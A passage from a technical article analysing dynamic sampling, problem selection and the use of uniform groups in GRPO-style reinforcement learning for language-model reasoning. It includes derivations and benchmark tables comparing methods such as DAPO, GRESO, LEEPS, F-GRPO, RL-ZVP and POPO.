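|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore attempts cut off by the length limit | 36% |
| + looser upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, 8 points, and took the model past the 47% that DeepSeek had reached from the same base model. But Yu and colleagues added it last, so the table doesn't show what it would add to plain GRPO. When two changes partly solve the same problem, the gain they share is counted under the one added first. The changes also weren't strictly cumulative. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for running DAPO on the open-source training software verl, the best run left out the first change because it overlaps with the length penalty.

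In later runs reported in the same documentation, the full method reached 52%, and a run without dynamic sampling reached 50% with the same type of hardware and software version. A run that also lacked the equal weighting of tokens reached 44%, though on different hardware. In these runs, dynamic sampling added 2 points (less than one of the AIME's 30 problems) instead of 8, and equal weighting seemed to add 6 instead of 1.

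Counting progress in updates also makes dynamic sampling look more efficient than it is. Yu and colleagues report that DAPO passed DeepSeek's result with half as many training steps, but each step now includes as many attempts as it takes to fill the batch. Xu and Ding point out that the number of sampling steps is normally a multiple of the reported number, such as five times. Yu and colleagues reply that total training time hardly changes, because the hardware has to wait for the longest responses anyway and the model needs fewer updates to reach the same accuracy.

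That may be true on a large cluster with spare capacity, but other researchers have found the extra computation harder to accommodate. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, dynamic sampling required 1.87 times as many attempts and lengthened each pass through the data by about 40%, while the correlation with the reference scores rose by less than 0.01. The developers went back to GRPO. Only 15.75% of their GRPO groups had been uniform, so replacing exactly those groups would have taken about 1.19 times as many attempts.

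Some of the excess may come from sampling in whole rounds. In verl's example settings, each round covers 1,536 problems. If 60% of the groups are mixed, one round produces about 922 mixed groups. The program trains on the first 512 and discards the other 410. If ten rounds don't produce 512 mixed groups, the program stops with an error.

### Which groups survive

If the attempts at a problem are independent and each passes with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts is mixed is

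P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all attempts pass and that all fail. The share of passes in the surviving groups is, on average,

(p − p^G) / P(mixed)

because the filter removes the all-pass groups from the numerator and all uniform groups from the denominator. This gives:

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group, G = 16 | Chance of a mixed group, G = 64 | Average share of passes in mixed groups, G = 16 |
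|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% | 8.9% |
| 20% | 97% | 100% | 20.6% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 95% | 56% | 96% | 91.1% |
| 99% | 15% | 47% | 93.3% |

In the filtered batch, a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts therefore looks like one it solves once in fifteen. If the model improves from 1% to 5% on such a problem, its success rate rises fivefold, but the share of passes in the batch rises by only a third. This makes the average reward in filtered batches a poor measure of progress.

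In the surviving groups, between 1 and 15 of the 16 attempts pass. The filter keeps out of the update both problems that the model always solves, which would correspond to continuous reward, and problems that it never solves. This changes the reward schedule little, because the removed groups already have no effect on the update in GRPO. For a rat it would be a major change, because a rat that presses for a long time without a pellet presses less.

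Uniform groups are common. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports the share of mixed groups over the first 200 training steps of three Qwen3 base models, with 8 attempts per problem. That share was about 34% for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion weights, and between 44% and 49% for the larger ones. For the smallest model, just over 60% of groups were all wrong. As model size increased, more of the uniform groups were all correct. At these rates, filling a batch with mixed groups would take two to three times as many attempts.

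DAPO needs the most attempts for the hardest and easiest problems. If every problem had a success rate of 1%, it would need 108 attempts on average to get one mixed group of 16, compared with 29 at 5%. Xu and Ding analyze a different procedure that keeps sampling the same problem until it has a pass and a fail. For a problem with success rate p, this takes an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts, which is 3 at 50%, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%.

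### Why the relative weight of problems stays the same

With GRPO, the model learns no less from hard problems after filtering, even though they make up a smaller share of the batch.

Let D(x) be the chance that the program draws problem x, and M(x) the chance that a group for x is mixed. Let U(x) be the average update from a group for x at the current weights, counting uniform groups as zero. Without filtering, problem x contributes D(x) · U(x) to the average update.

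Filtering changes the share of groups that belong to x. If M̄ is the proportion of all sampled groups that are mixed, this share becomes D(x) · M(x)/M̄. Filtering also raises the average update from a group for x to U(x)/M(x), because it removes only zeros from the average. Multiplying the two gives

[D(x) · M(x)/M̄] · [U(x)/M(x)] = D(x) · U(x)/M̄

M(x) cancels, so every problem's contribution grows by the same factor, 1/M̄.

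Suppose half the problems have a success rate of 1% and half have 50%. With 16 attempts per problem, filtering reduces the hard problems' share of groups from 50% to 13%. But the average update from a surviving hard-problem group is 6.7 times the average over all hard-problem groups before filtering, which exactly offsets the removed groups. The average probability of keeping a group, M̄, is 0.57, so the contributions of both kinds of problem grow by a factor of 1.74.

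The filter does reduce noise. To get 512 mixed groups in this example, the program samples about 890 groups, and the update reflects all of them because the discarded groups would have added nothing. When noise dominates the update, the filter multiplies the size of the noise relative to the useful part by about √M̄, which here reduces it by about a quarter. The larger update matters less, because Yu and colleagues use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's change by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a constant factor such as 1/M̄ largely cancels.

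So dynamic sampling should act much like a larger batch. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for not refilling batches in its experiments. A fair test of dynamic sampling would therefore give plain GRPO the same number of attempts per update, which the AIME comparison did not do.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, arguing that on hard problems, filtering makes the model avoid its wrong answers instead of learning from its rare correct ones. They base this on a proof that, for G attempts at a problem with success rate p, filtering multiplies the average advantage of correct answers by 1/(1 − p^(G−1)) and that of wrong answers by 1/(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)). With 16 attempts and a success rate of 10%, the factors are 1.00 and 1.26.

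The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. About 21% of the wrong answers to this problem are in all-wrong groups, where their advantage is zero. Dropping them increases the average advantage of the wrong answers by 26% in magnitude but leaves the total unchanged. Within each mixed group, the positive advantages of the correct answers still balance the negative advantages of the wrong ones.

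As a remedy, Gan and colleagues double the advantage of correct answers when fewer than half of a group's attempts pass. This raised average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks from 34.6% with DAPO to 39.6% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 41.5% to 46.9% for one with 8 billion. These large gains suggest that rare correct answers deserve more weight than GRPO gives them, but they are not evidence that filtering had reduced that weight.

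### When filtering does change what the model learns

The proof depends on uniform groups contributing exactly zero. DAPO has no KL term, but in training that includes one, these groups do contribute, because the term acts on every attempt whether or not the answer is correct. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) describes experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that included a KL term and an entropy term, which rewards varied output. On hard problems, applying the filter to these terms as well reduced instability, but leaving both terms out worked best.

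The proof also fails when problems share a baseline. If the baseline is 0.5 for every problem, each attempt in an all-wrong group has an advantage of −0.5, so dropping the group removes part of the update. If a single weight sets the log-odds of success on a problem, all-wrong groups of 16 supply 43% of the problem's average update at a success rate of 1%, and almost none at 50%. Filtering would therefore cut the harder problem's weight, relative to the easier one, to 57% of what it was.

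Groups in which every answer is wrong can help in this simple case because making the wrong answers less likely makes the right ones more likely. A language model can give many other wrong answers instead, so the same update could be mostly noise.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested this with a version of REINFORCE that uses rewards of 1 and −1 without subtracting a group mean. Except for scale, this is the same as using rewards of 1 and 0 with a shared baseline of 0.5. They sampled four attempts at each problem, so groups were often all right or all wrong. At a success rate of 5%, all four attempts fail 81% of the time.

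When they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, removing all-wrong groups brought the largest improvement in training reward. Removing only all-correct groups did little. Removing both kinds gave slightly better reward and steadier entropy, and then dividing by the standard deviation added little more. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was:

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
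|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, without uniform groups | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mainly because it ignores all-wrong groups. The match between the last two rows supports this, but they also found that subtracting each group's mean reward, which also gives uniform groups an advantage of zero, did not improve the training reward. If ignoring all-wrong groups were enough, this version should also have done better than plain REINFORCE.

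These results are weak evidence about whether adding dynamic sampling to GRPO helps. They show the benefit of removing uniform groups from a method that would otherwise learn from them, and GRPO already has that benefit.

### Tests of filtering with group baselines

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, found no benefit from dynamic sampling. Lian trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 8 attempts per problem, accuracy with dynamic sampling peaked at around step 75 and then fell behind that of a run without it. Each training step also took over 25% longer.

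DAPO without dynamic sampling scored 53.3% on GSM8K, compared with 50.8% for GRPO and 50.3% for PPO. But Lian gives no benchmark scores for DAPO with dynamic sampling, so the evidence against dynamic sampling comes only from the Countdown curves for one small model.

Lian's explanation is that dynamic sampling may remove all the correct responses to a problem, so that a poor response beats the group average and training reinforces it. This can't happen in DAPO as Yu and colleagues describe it, because the filter keeps or drops whole groups of responses. In a mixed group with pass-or-fail rewards, only a correct answer can score above average. Lian also found that dynamic sampling raised the training objective without raising accuracy, and took this as a sign that the two were misaligned. A simpler explanation is that removing zeros from an average raises it, even if the model learns nothing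 more.

Khatri and colleagues tested a filter that takes less compute because it drops uniform groups without replacing them. The update then averages over only the mixed groups. Because the program samples no extra attempts, the update contains no new information. Given the proof, the filter should probably make little difference with an optimiser such as AdamW.

They trained a model with 8 billion weights and fitted a curve to its accuracy to estimate the level at which it would stop improving. In an early comparison, the filter raised this level. But in longer runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, which combined the filter with several other improvements, removing it changed the level by no more than 0.02, which is within the variation between repeated runs of the same recipe. The early comparison used a less stable recipe, which may have been more sensitive to the size of the updates.

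The evidence for dynamic sampling is weaker than the original 8-point gain suggests. It probably helps when batches are small and most groups are uniform, since a larger effective batch helps most in those conditions.

### Dropping a problem for good

DAPO checks a problem again each time it comes up, which takes another 16 attempts. A problem that the model cannot solve early in training can therefore be included later, when a few attempts succeed, and an easy problem can return if the model starts to make mistakes on it.

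Khatri and colleagues save some of this computation by permanently removing any problem with a pass rate of at least 90%, reasoning that a problem that has become easy usually stays easy. This raised the accuracy at which they expected improvement to stop. *ReNCE* (2026), which trains models by a different method, combines both approaches. It permanently removes problems once their pass rate exceeds 80%, and at each visit it skips problems on which more than half of the attempts pass.

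Unlike DAPO's filter, these rules discard groups from which the model would have learned something, so they change the relative weight of problems. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains both correct and incorrect answers 81% of the time. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of success, GRPO's average update for that problem in a large group is 60% as strong as for a problem the model solves half the time. Permanently removing the problem reduces its update to zero for the rest of training.

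It can also remove a problem by mistake. If the pass rate comes from a single group of 16 attempts, a problem that the model solves 80% of the time has a 14% chance of reaching the 90% threshold by luck. Under DAPO, such a chance result would leave the problem out of training for one visit at most. Other methods try to avoid both these mistakes and the wasted attempts by predicting a problem's difficulty before sampling it.

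## Choosing problems by predicted success rate

Dynamic sampling discards uniform groups only after the model has written every attempt in them. If 80% of groups are uniform, filling a batch takes about five times as many attempts as the update uses. In *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), mixed groups fell to about 20% of the total late in the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training that model with dynamic sampling took 178 hours on eight GPUs, and 156 of those hours were spent writing attempts. A program that could predict a problem's success rate before sampling would save much of this time.

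### Why the middle carries the most signal

As before, suppose a single weight sets the log-odds that the model solves a problem. The average gradient from one attempt is then p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is also the variance of the reward. It is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1%, so an attempt at the easier problem moves its weight about 25 times as far on average. GRPO divides by the reward's standard deviation, which reduces the ratio to about 5.

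The argument assumes that every problem's log-odds are equally easy to move and that learning one problem doesn't help with another. It also considers only the immediate effect of an update. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same peak without the single weight. It assumes that all passing attempts share one gradient, all failing attempts share another, and clipping has no effect. The update then depends on the total positive advantage, which is largest when half the attempts pass. But it also depends on the distance between the two gradients, which could differ between easy and hard problems.

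Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer a different proof. They consider training with a KL penalty of strength β and measure how far the current model is from the best policy under that penalty:

D = log(1 − p + p · e^(1/β)) − p/β

They state that D is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), which peaks at p = 0.5, but their derivation drops some terms and the inequality does not always hold. For p = 0.5 and β = 1, D is 0.120, below the stated minimum of 0.125. The two sides are close only when β is large. *DeepSeekMath* uses β = 0.04, and at that value D peaks at a success rate of about 4%. D measures how much the model has to change, which does not necessarily match how fast it learns.

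### Earlier filters

The experiments by Bae and colleagues support the middle better than their proof does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with 16 attempts per problem and kept only problems whose share of passes fell within a given range, sampling more until the batch was full. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was:

| Share of passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Any | 26.3% |
| Mixed groups only | 27.3% |
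| 20% to 80% | 29.8% |
| 30% to 70% | 30.1% |
| 40% to 60% | 29.9% |

For a 7B model, the 30% to 70% range raised accuracy from 39.6% to 41.8%. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Removing only the all-wrong groups lowered the 3B model's accuracy to 24.9%, although such groups should barely affect GRPO's update. The method also uses compute on every attempt it discards. With the 40% to 60% range, the model passed plain GRPO's best validation score in fewer than half as many updates, but filling each batch could take so many attempts that training took longer overall.

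Zheng and colleagues skip problems before sampling. In their training run, over 90% of the problems that gave a uniform group had also given one in an earlier pass through the data. But about 20% of problems with a uniform group in their past later gave a mixed one, so dropping them permanently would lose useful problems. Their method, GRESO, therefore skips a problem with probability

1 − c^z

where z is the number of uniform groups in a row that the problem has just produced. If c is 0.5, the program skips a problem half the time after one uniform group and 87.5% of the time after three. It adjusts c at every step, separately for easy and hard problems, to keep about 8% of groups all correct and 17% all wrong. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRESO cut the number of attempts from 13.1 million to 6.3 million and training time from 178 hours to 88. Average accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 57.8% for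 dynamic sampling.

GRESO has no information about a problem that the model has never tried. Kim and colleagues get some from a few pilot attempts. In one setting, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 384 problems, then 48 more at up to 128 of those it solved between 12.5% and 75% of the time. With 64 or 128 attempts per problem, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many attempts as this method to reach the same accuracy. With 16 per problem, half of them in the pilot, the method saved almost no attempts for two of the four models.

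### LEEPS: predicting from similar problems

*LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the success rate of an untried problem from the model's results on similar ones. Before training, it runs the model on every problem and stores the activations of one upper layer at the last token, which form a list of numbers representing the problem. Two problems are similar if their lists, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction. The estimate is the average success rate of up to 64 similar problems with known results, weighted by similarity. If three such problems have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and success rates of 50%, 25% and 100%, the estimate is (0.45 + 0.20 + 0.30)/2.0, or 47.5%.

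Each training step then works as follows:

1. The program draws 4,096 candidate problems, of which it will use 256.
2. It puts problems whose latest group was mixed into a known set, and the rest into an uncertain set. The uncertain set includes untried problems and those whose latest group was uniform.
3. It draws from the known set with probability proportional to p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the success rate in the latest group.
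4. It ranks the uncertain problems by (1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|)/√(n + 1) and takes the highest. Here p̂ is the estimate from similar problems and n is the number of times the program has already selected the problem.
5. The model makes eight attempts at each selected problem, and the program records the results.

The share taken from the uncertain set, ρ, depends on how many mixed groups each set has recently produced. The program aims for 90% mixed groups overall:

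ρ · (mixed share, uncertain) + (1 − ρ) · (mixed share, known) = 0.9

If 60% of recent groups from the uncertain set and 95% from the known set were mixed, ρ is 0.05/0.35, or 14%, which is about 37 of the 256 problems. If the uncertain set starts to produce more mixed groups, the program explores more. Two earlier predictors show why this balance matters. DPS produced many mixed groups but kept returning to a small part of the training set, while MoPPS covered more problems but produced fewer mixed groups early in training.

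Liang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: attempts | 7B: accuracy | 7B: attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0% | 573,000 | 45.2% | 369,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 38.0% | 1,260,000 | 45.6% | 768,000 |
| MoPPS | 38.0% | 573,000 | 45.8% | 369,000 |
| DPS | 38.2% | 573,000 | 45.8% | 369,000 |
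| LEEPS | 39.2% | 573,000 | 47.5% | 369,000 |

Selecting problems added only about two seconds per step, so LEEPS took as long as GRPO (6.8 hours for the smaller model and 12.1 for the larger). Dynamic sampling took 10.4 and 16.4 hours. When Liang and colleagues ran GRPO for longer, the smaller model needed 520 steps to reach the accuracy it had reached in 270 with LEEPS. The larger model achieved its best GRPO score at step 270 and passed that score at step 150 with LEEPS. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, LEEPS scored 24.3% and dynamic sampling scored 24.2%, but LEEPS used about a quarter of the attempts.

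The reduction in attempts is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. About three quarters of the 7B model's lead over DPS comes from two competitions with a total of 70 problems. But the attempt counts leave out the results that Liang and colleagues collected on all 17,917 problems before training to choose which layer to use. They found that 2,048 problems would have been enough.

The experiments also suggest that finding new problems that give mixed groups matters more than favouring known problems with success rates near 50%. Drawing known problems at random, without the variance weighting, lowered accuracy by 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. Choosing uncertain problems at random lowered it by 1.7 points for both.

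Other methods learn to predict reward variance. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) trains a separate selector to predict it before the model makes any attempts, and *CERO* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between its predictions and the variation observed later. But variance is not always the best target. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) compared six objectives for distributing attempts, and one based on variance came first in only 6 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

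### Hard problems and rare solutions

A problem the model solves 2% of the time has the same reward variance as one it solves 98% of the time, but far more room for improvement. GRPO already gives larger updates to problems with middling success rates, and selecting by variance adds to this effect. In the single-weight case with large groups, the update for a problem solved 50% of the time is 2.3 times that for one solved 5% of the time. Drawing problems in proportion to p(1 − p) raises this ratio to 12.

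Kim and colleagues set uneven limits because a hard problem is likely to move towards a middling success rate as training continues, while an easy one has already passed that point. Removing their upper limit made little difference to final accuracy, even though the variance argument treats problems with success rates above 75% as no more useful than those below 25%.

The middle can also hide rare solutions. Suppose half of the attempts at a problem pass, but only 5% use an unusual correct method. *F-GRPO* gives the chance that a group of G attempts is mixed but contains no example of a method with probability τ:

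(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

In this example, the chance is 45% for groups of 2, 66% for groups of 8 and 19% for groups of 32. It is lower for groups of 2 because small groups are often uniform and change nothing, and lower for groups of 32 because large groups usually include the rare method. With 8 attempts, training often reinforces only the common method. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the rare method can then become less likely even as the success rate rises.

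To counter this, F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by

(1 − share of passes)^γ

With γ = 0.5, the factor is 0.94 for a group with 1 pass in 8 and 0.35 for a group with 7 passes in 8. In the single-weight case, the factor makes the update strongest at a success rate of one third instead of one half.

*F-GRPO* reports both pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the averages on six mathematics benchmarks were:

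| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 8, lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

GRPO made single attempts much more accurate but reduced the range of problems that the model could solve at all. F-GRPO restored that range with a quarter of the attempts that groups of 32 require. However, lowering the learning rate to match F-GRPO's smaller average advantage recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO gained in pass@256, so most of the gain may come from smaller updates.

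A test on mazes gives stronger evidence for shifting weight towards hard problems. Each maze had a single correct path, so there were no alternative solutions to lose. Across six group sizes, GRPO reached a pass@1 of 66% to 76%, and F-GRPO with γ = 0.5 reached 74% to 94%.

The remedy of Gan and colleagues, doubling the advantage of correct answers in groups that mostly fail, leaves easier problems alone. In the single-weight case, it nearly doubles the update for a problem at 10% and moves the peak to about 36%, close to F-GRPO's. Average accuracy also depended on the size of the multiplier:

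| Multiplier for correct answers | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DAPO) | 34.6% | 41.5% |
| 1.5 | 39.0% | 44.9% |
| 2 | 39.6% | 46.9% |
| 2.5 | 36.3% | 44.5% |

Doubling also raised the share of problems that the models solved at least once, from 55.9% to 62.1% and from 62.9% to 68.8%. The models had 8 or 32 attempts at each problem, depending on the benchmark. Giving rare successes extra weight therefore seems compatible with a wide range of solutions, at least up to a point. Both this method and F-GRPO act after the model has made its attempts, so developers could combine either with LEEPS.

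### A steady rate of reward

Selecting problems by success rate changes the reward schedule. If every selected problem has a success rate near 50%, the model earns about 256 rewards in a step of 512 attempts, however skilled it is. On a fixed set of problems, a model that improved from 25% to 75% would earn three times as many rewards per step. Selection near 50% is like increasing the force needed to press a lever as a rat grows stronger, so that half its presses still earn a pellet.

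Bae and colleagues observed this effect with their 20% to 80% filter. The rate of reward stayed the same throughout the run, with the model failing about half of its attempts, even though the problems became harder. When they gave the same batches to the model from before training and to the fully trained model, both failed more often on the later batches.

LEEPS controls the rate of reward less tightly because it targets the share of mixed groups. With eight attempts per problem, 90% of groups would be mixed whether every problem in the batch had a success rate of 25% or every problem had a rate of 75%. LEEPS pushes the rate of reward towards one half only by favouring problems with success rates near 50%.

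Selection does not change the contingency between answer and reward, but it keeps the effective contingency high as the model improves. On a fixed set of problems, the effective contingency falls as more groups contain only correct answers. Selection can prevent this only while the training set still contains problems that the model solves only some of the time.

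## Learning from groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Prompt Left Behind* that uniform groups, which filtering and problem selection treat as worthless, are useful for training. Sixteen answers that are all right or all wrong still show what works or what doesn't, and the computation that produced them has already been done. In their runs, writing attempts took about half of each training step, and between 30% and 99% of the groups in a batch were uniform. They also object that GRPO rewards a right answer only if another attempt in the same group is wrong.

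### What a uniform group can teach

The policy-gradient rule supports this argument up to a point. Averaged over all passing attempts at a problem, the gradient ∇ log π(y | x) equals ∇p/p, where ∇p is the direction that raises the success rate p. Averaged over failing attempts, it equals −∇p/(1 − p). Training that reinforces every attempt in an all-right group, or discourages every attempt in an all-wrong group, therefore moves the weights the right way on average. With advantages of +1 and −1, uniform groups of G attempts would add this to the average update:

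[p^(G−1) + (1 − p)^(G−1)] · ∇p

However, uniform groups are most common where ∇p is smallest. If a single weight sets the log-odds of success, learning from uniform groups of 16 answers would increase GRPO's average update by 14% at a success rate of 5%, and by 23% at 1%. If the model always or never solves a problem, ∇p is zero and the group adds only noise. A group of all right answers then reinforces whatever the model happened to write, as in Williams's example of a unit that earns a positive reward for either output.

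### A fixed sign, scaled by uncertainty

The method that Le and colleagues propose, RL-ZVP, leaves mixed groups to GRPO. In a uniform group, it gives the token at position t the advantage

all right: A_t = α · H_t

all wrong: A_t = −α · (H_max − H_t)

where H_t is the entropy at that position, H_max is the highest entropy in the attempt, and α is 0.1. If three tokens have entropies of 0, 0.7 and 2, their advantages are 0, 0.07 and 0.2 in an all-right group, and −0.2, −0.13 and 0 in an all-wrong one. Uncertain tokens, where the reasoning can branch, get most of the credit for a success but only a light penalty for a failure, so that the model can try them again.

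The sign of the update now depends on whether the answer is correct, and its size depends on the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy. Entropy is the same whichever token the model picks, so it does not favour one token over another at the same position. RL-ZVP therefore restores a link between answer and update, but only the weak one described above, because the group contains no attempt with the opposite result to compare against.

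Le and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | 1.7B: accuracy | 1.7B: attempts | 8B: accuracy | 8B: attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% | 172,000 | 49.9% | 541,000 |
| Dynamic sampling, limited attempts | 30.6% | 172,000 | 35.1% | 827,000 |
| Dynamic sampling, as many updates as GRPO | 32.9% | 422,000 | 49.6% | 2,859,000 |
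| RL-ZVP | 33.9% | 172,000 | 55.1% | 541,000 |

The comparison between RL-ZVP and GRPO is fair because both used the same number of attempts and updates. The 35.1% for dynamic sampling means little, because that method used up its attempts after 32 updates, while RL-ZVP made 1,056. The 8B model solved only about 2% of the problems at first, so filling batches with mixed groups took many attempts.

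The evidence that scaling by entropy explains the gain is weaker. On three of the benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 46.8% with GRPO, 49.9% with RL-ZVP and 46.9% with constant advantages of +1 and −1. Le and colleagues conclude that the scaling is essential. But under RL-ZVP a token would need an entropy of 10 to get an advantage of 1, so the constant version also made much larger updates, which may be why it scored lower. The results also vary erratically with α, from 47.8% at 0.001 to 46.8% at 0.05 and 49.9% at 0.1. Training with α at 0.001 should be almost the same as GRPO, which scored 46.8%, so differences of about a point are probably noise. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gain over GRPO across all six benchmarks was only 1.2 points.

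In *Beyond Entropy*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on uniform groups alone. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the share of questions that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts was 62.3% before training and 61.3% after RL-ZVP. This result shows no sign of a benefit from RL-ZVP, but it does not rule one out, because this share can fall while the accuracy of single attempts rises.

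Their own method raised the share to 64.5%. It gives each token in a uniform group an advantage proportional to

δ_t = log π(token | problem, reference answer) − log π(token | problem)

which is negative if seeing the reference answer makes the token less likely. To check that δ reflects correctness, Xu and colleagues had the model continue from selected tokens. About 48% of continuations passed after tokens with a strongly negative δ, compared with 57% when they selected tokens near the neutral point. A positive δ made little difference. The method seems to identify some mistakes, using information from the reference answer that the pass-or-fail verdict leaves out. It lengthens training by about 20%.

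When a model never solves a problem, it can also learn from a stronger model's solution. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares RL-ZVP with ReLIFT, which trains on such solutions to the hardest questions. For a model with 2 billion weights, RL-ZVP scored higher on text benchmarks (47.5 to 47.1), and ReLIFT scored higher on image benchmarks (60.4 to 59.5).

### Ranking attempts with a judge

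Attempts with the same verdict can still differ in the quality of their reasoning. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Arena*, use a second model to compare them:

1. The model makes eight attempts at a problem. If the group is mixed, training uses the ordinary reward.
2. If the group is uniform, the program pairs each new attempt with up to three earlier ones, namely the best, the worst and the median so far.
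3. The judge reads the problem, the reference answer and both attempts, then picks a winner or declares a tie.
4. The program gives each attempt a strength β, chosen to fit the verdicts as well as possible if attempt i beats attempt j with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(β_i − β_j))).
5. It rescales the strengths so that the weakest attempt gets a reward of 0 and the strongest gets 1, and computes advantages as usual.

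In a uniform group, the update now depends on the judge's ratings, and its sign no longer depends on whether the answer is correct. Training reinforces the wrong answers the judge rates highest and discourages the right answers it rates lowest. The rescaling also hides how much the attempts differ. If the eight rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the advantages run from +1.53 to −1.53, however slight the differences in quality. In a mixed group with four passes, the advantages are only +1 and −1.

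One published verdict shows what this can reinforce. The problem was to find how many different total scores are possible in a ten-question quiz, and the answer is 27. One attempt was a guess of 41 with almost no argument. The other gave 20, on the grounds that n questions allow 2n different scores, which is true for up to three questions but not for four, which allow nine. The judge preferred the second attempt, partly for its reasoning and partly because 20 is closer to 27. Closeness to the reference answer is weak evidence of a proof's quality, and training on this verdict reinforces the false generalisation along with the good habit of looking for a pattern in small cases.

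Zhou and colleagues trained Ministral-3-8B-Instruct and averaged scores over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming:

| Training | Average score | Attempts per update |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 46.3% | 908 |
| Judge's rankings for every group | 51.6% | 465 |
| Judge scores single attempts, uniform groups only | 51.3% | 660 |
| Judge ranks all pairs, uniform groups only | 53.5% | 459 |
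| Judge ranks selected pairs, uniform groups only | 53.9% | 455 |

The first run needed 908 attempts per update because it discarded uniform groups and sampled replacements. The last run needed half as many, and each step was 27% shorter. But these reductions don't count the computation used by the judge, DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion weights. It made an average of 7.7 comparisons per group of eight, or about one for every attempt by the much smaller model. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this extra computation, and the advantage might disappear if the runs were compared at equal total computation.

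In the second row, training on the judge's rankings alone, without the ordinary reward, brought 5.3 of the 7.6 points, so the model may be learning mainly from the preferences of a far stronger model that can see the answer. Those preferences would help whether or not uniform groups were a problem.

### Replacing the group with stored attempts

Some methods still take the training signal only from the answer check but find other ways to get mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, for each problem based on its history, so that the problem can provide a training signal again. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents Group Prioritized Off-Policy Optimization (POPO), which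 drops uniform groups as DAPO does but replaces them with the most recent mixed groups from earlier steps.

If 40% of new groups are mixed, POPO fills the other 60% of the batch with all the mixed groups from the previous step and half of those from the step before that. Each mixed group therefore contributes to 2.5 updates on average.

Since an older copy of the model wrote the stored attempts, POPO multiplies each stored token's contribution by

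π_old(token) / π_stored(token)

where π_old is the model at the start of the current step and π_stored is the older copy. A token that has since become half as likely counts half as much. Clipping still limits how far the weights move from π_old. When Mao and colleagues left out the correction on Countdown, the arithmetic game, performance collapsed. The same happened when they drew stored groups at random from a store ten times the size of a batch.

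The table gives accuracy, with training time in hours in brackets:

| Task and model | GRPO | DAPO | POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 53.8% (16) | 55.1% (30) | 55.1% (16) |
| Mathematics, 7B | 61.7% (31) | 63.2% (55) | 63.3% (34) |
| Countdown, 3B | 51.6% (2.8) | 61.5% (5.6) | 60.4% (3.2) |
| Geometry with images, 3B | 44.9% (6.8) | 50.6% (11.2) | 50.0% (6.8) |

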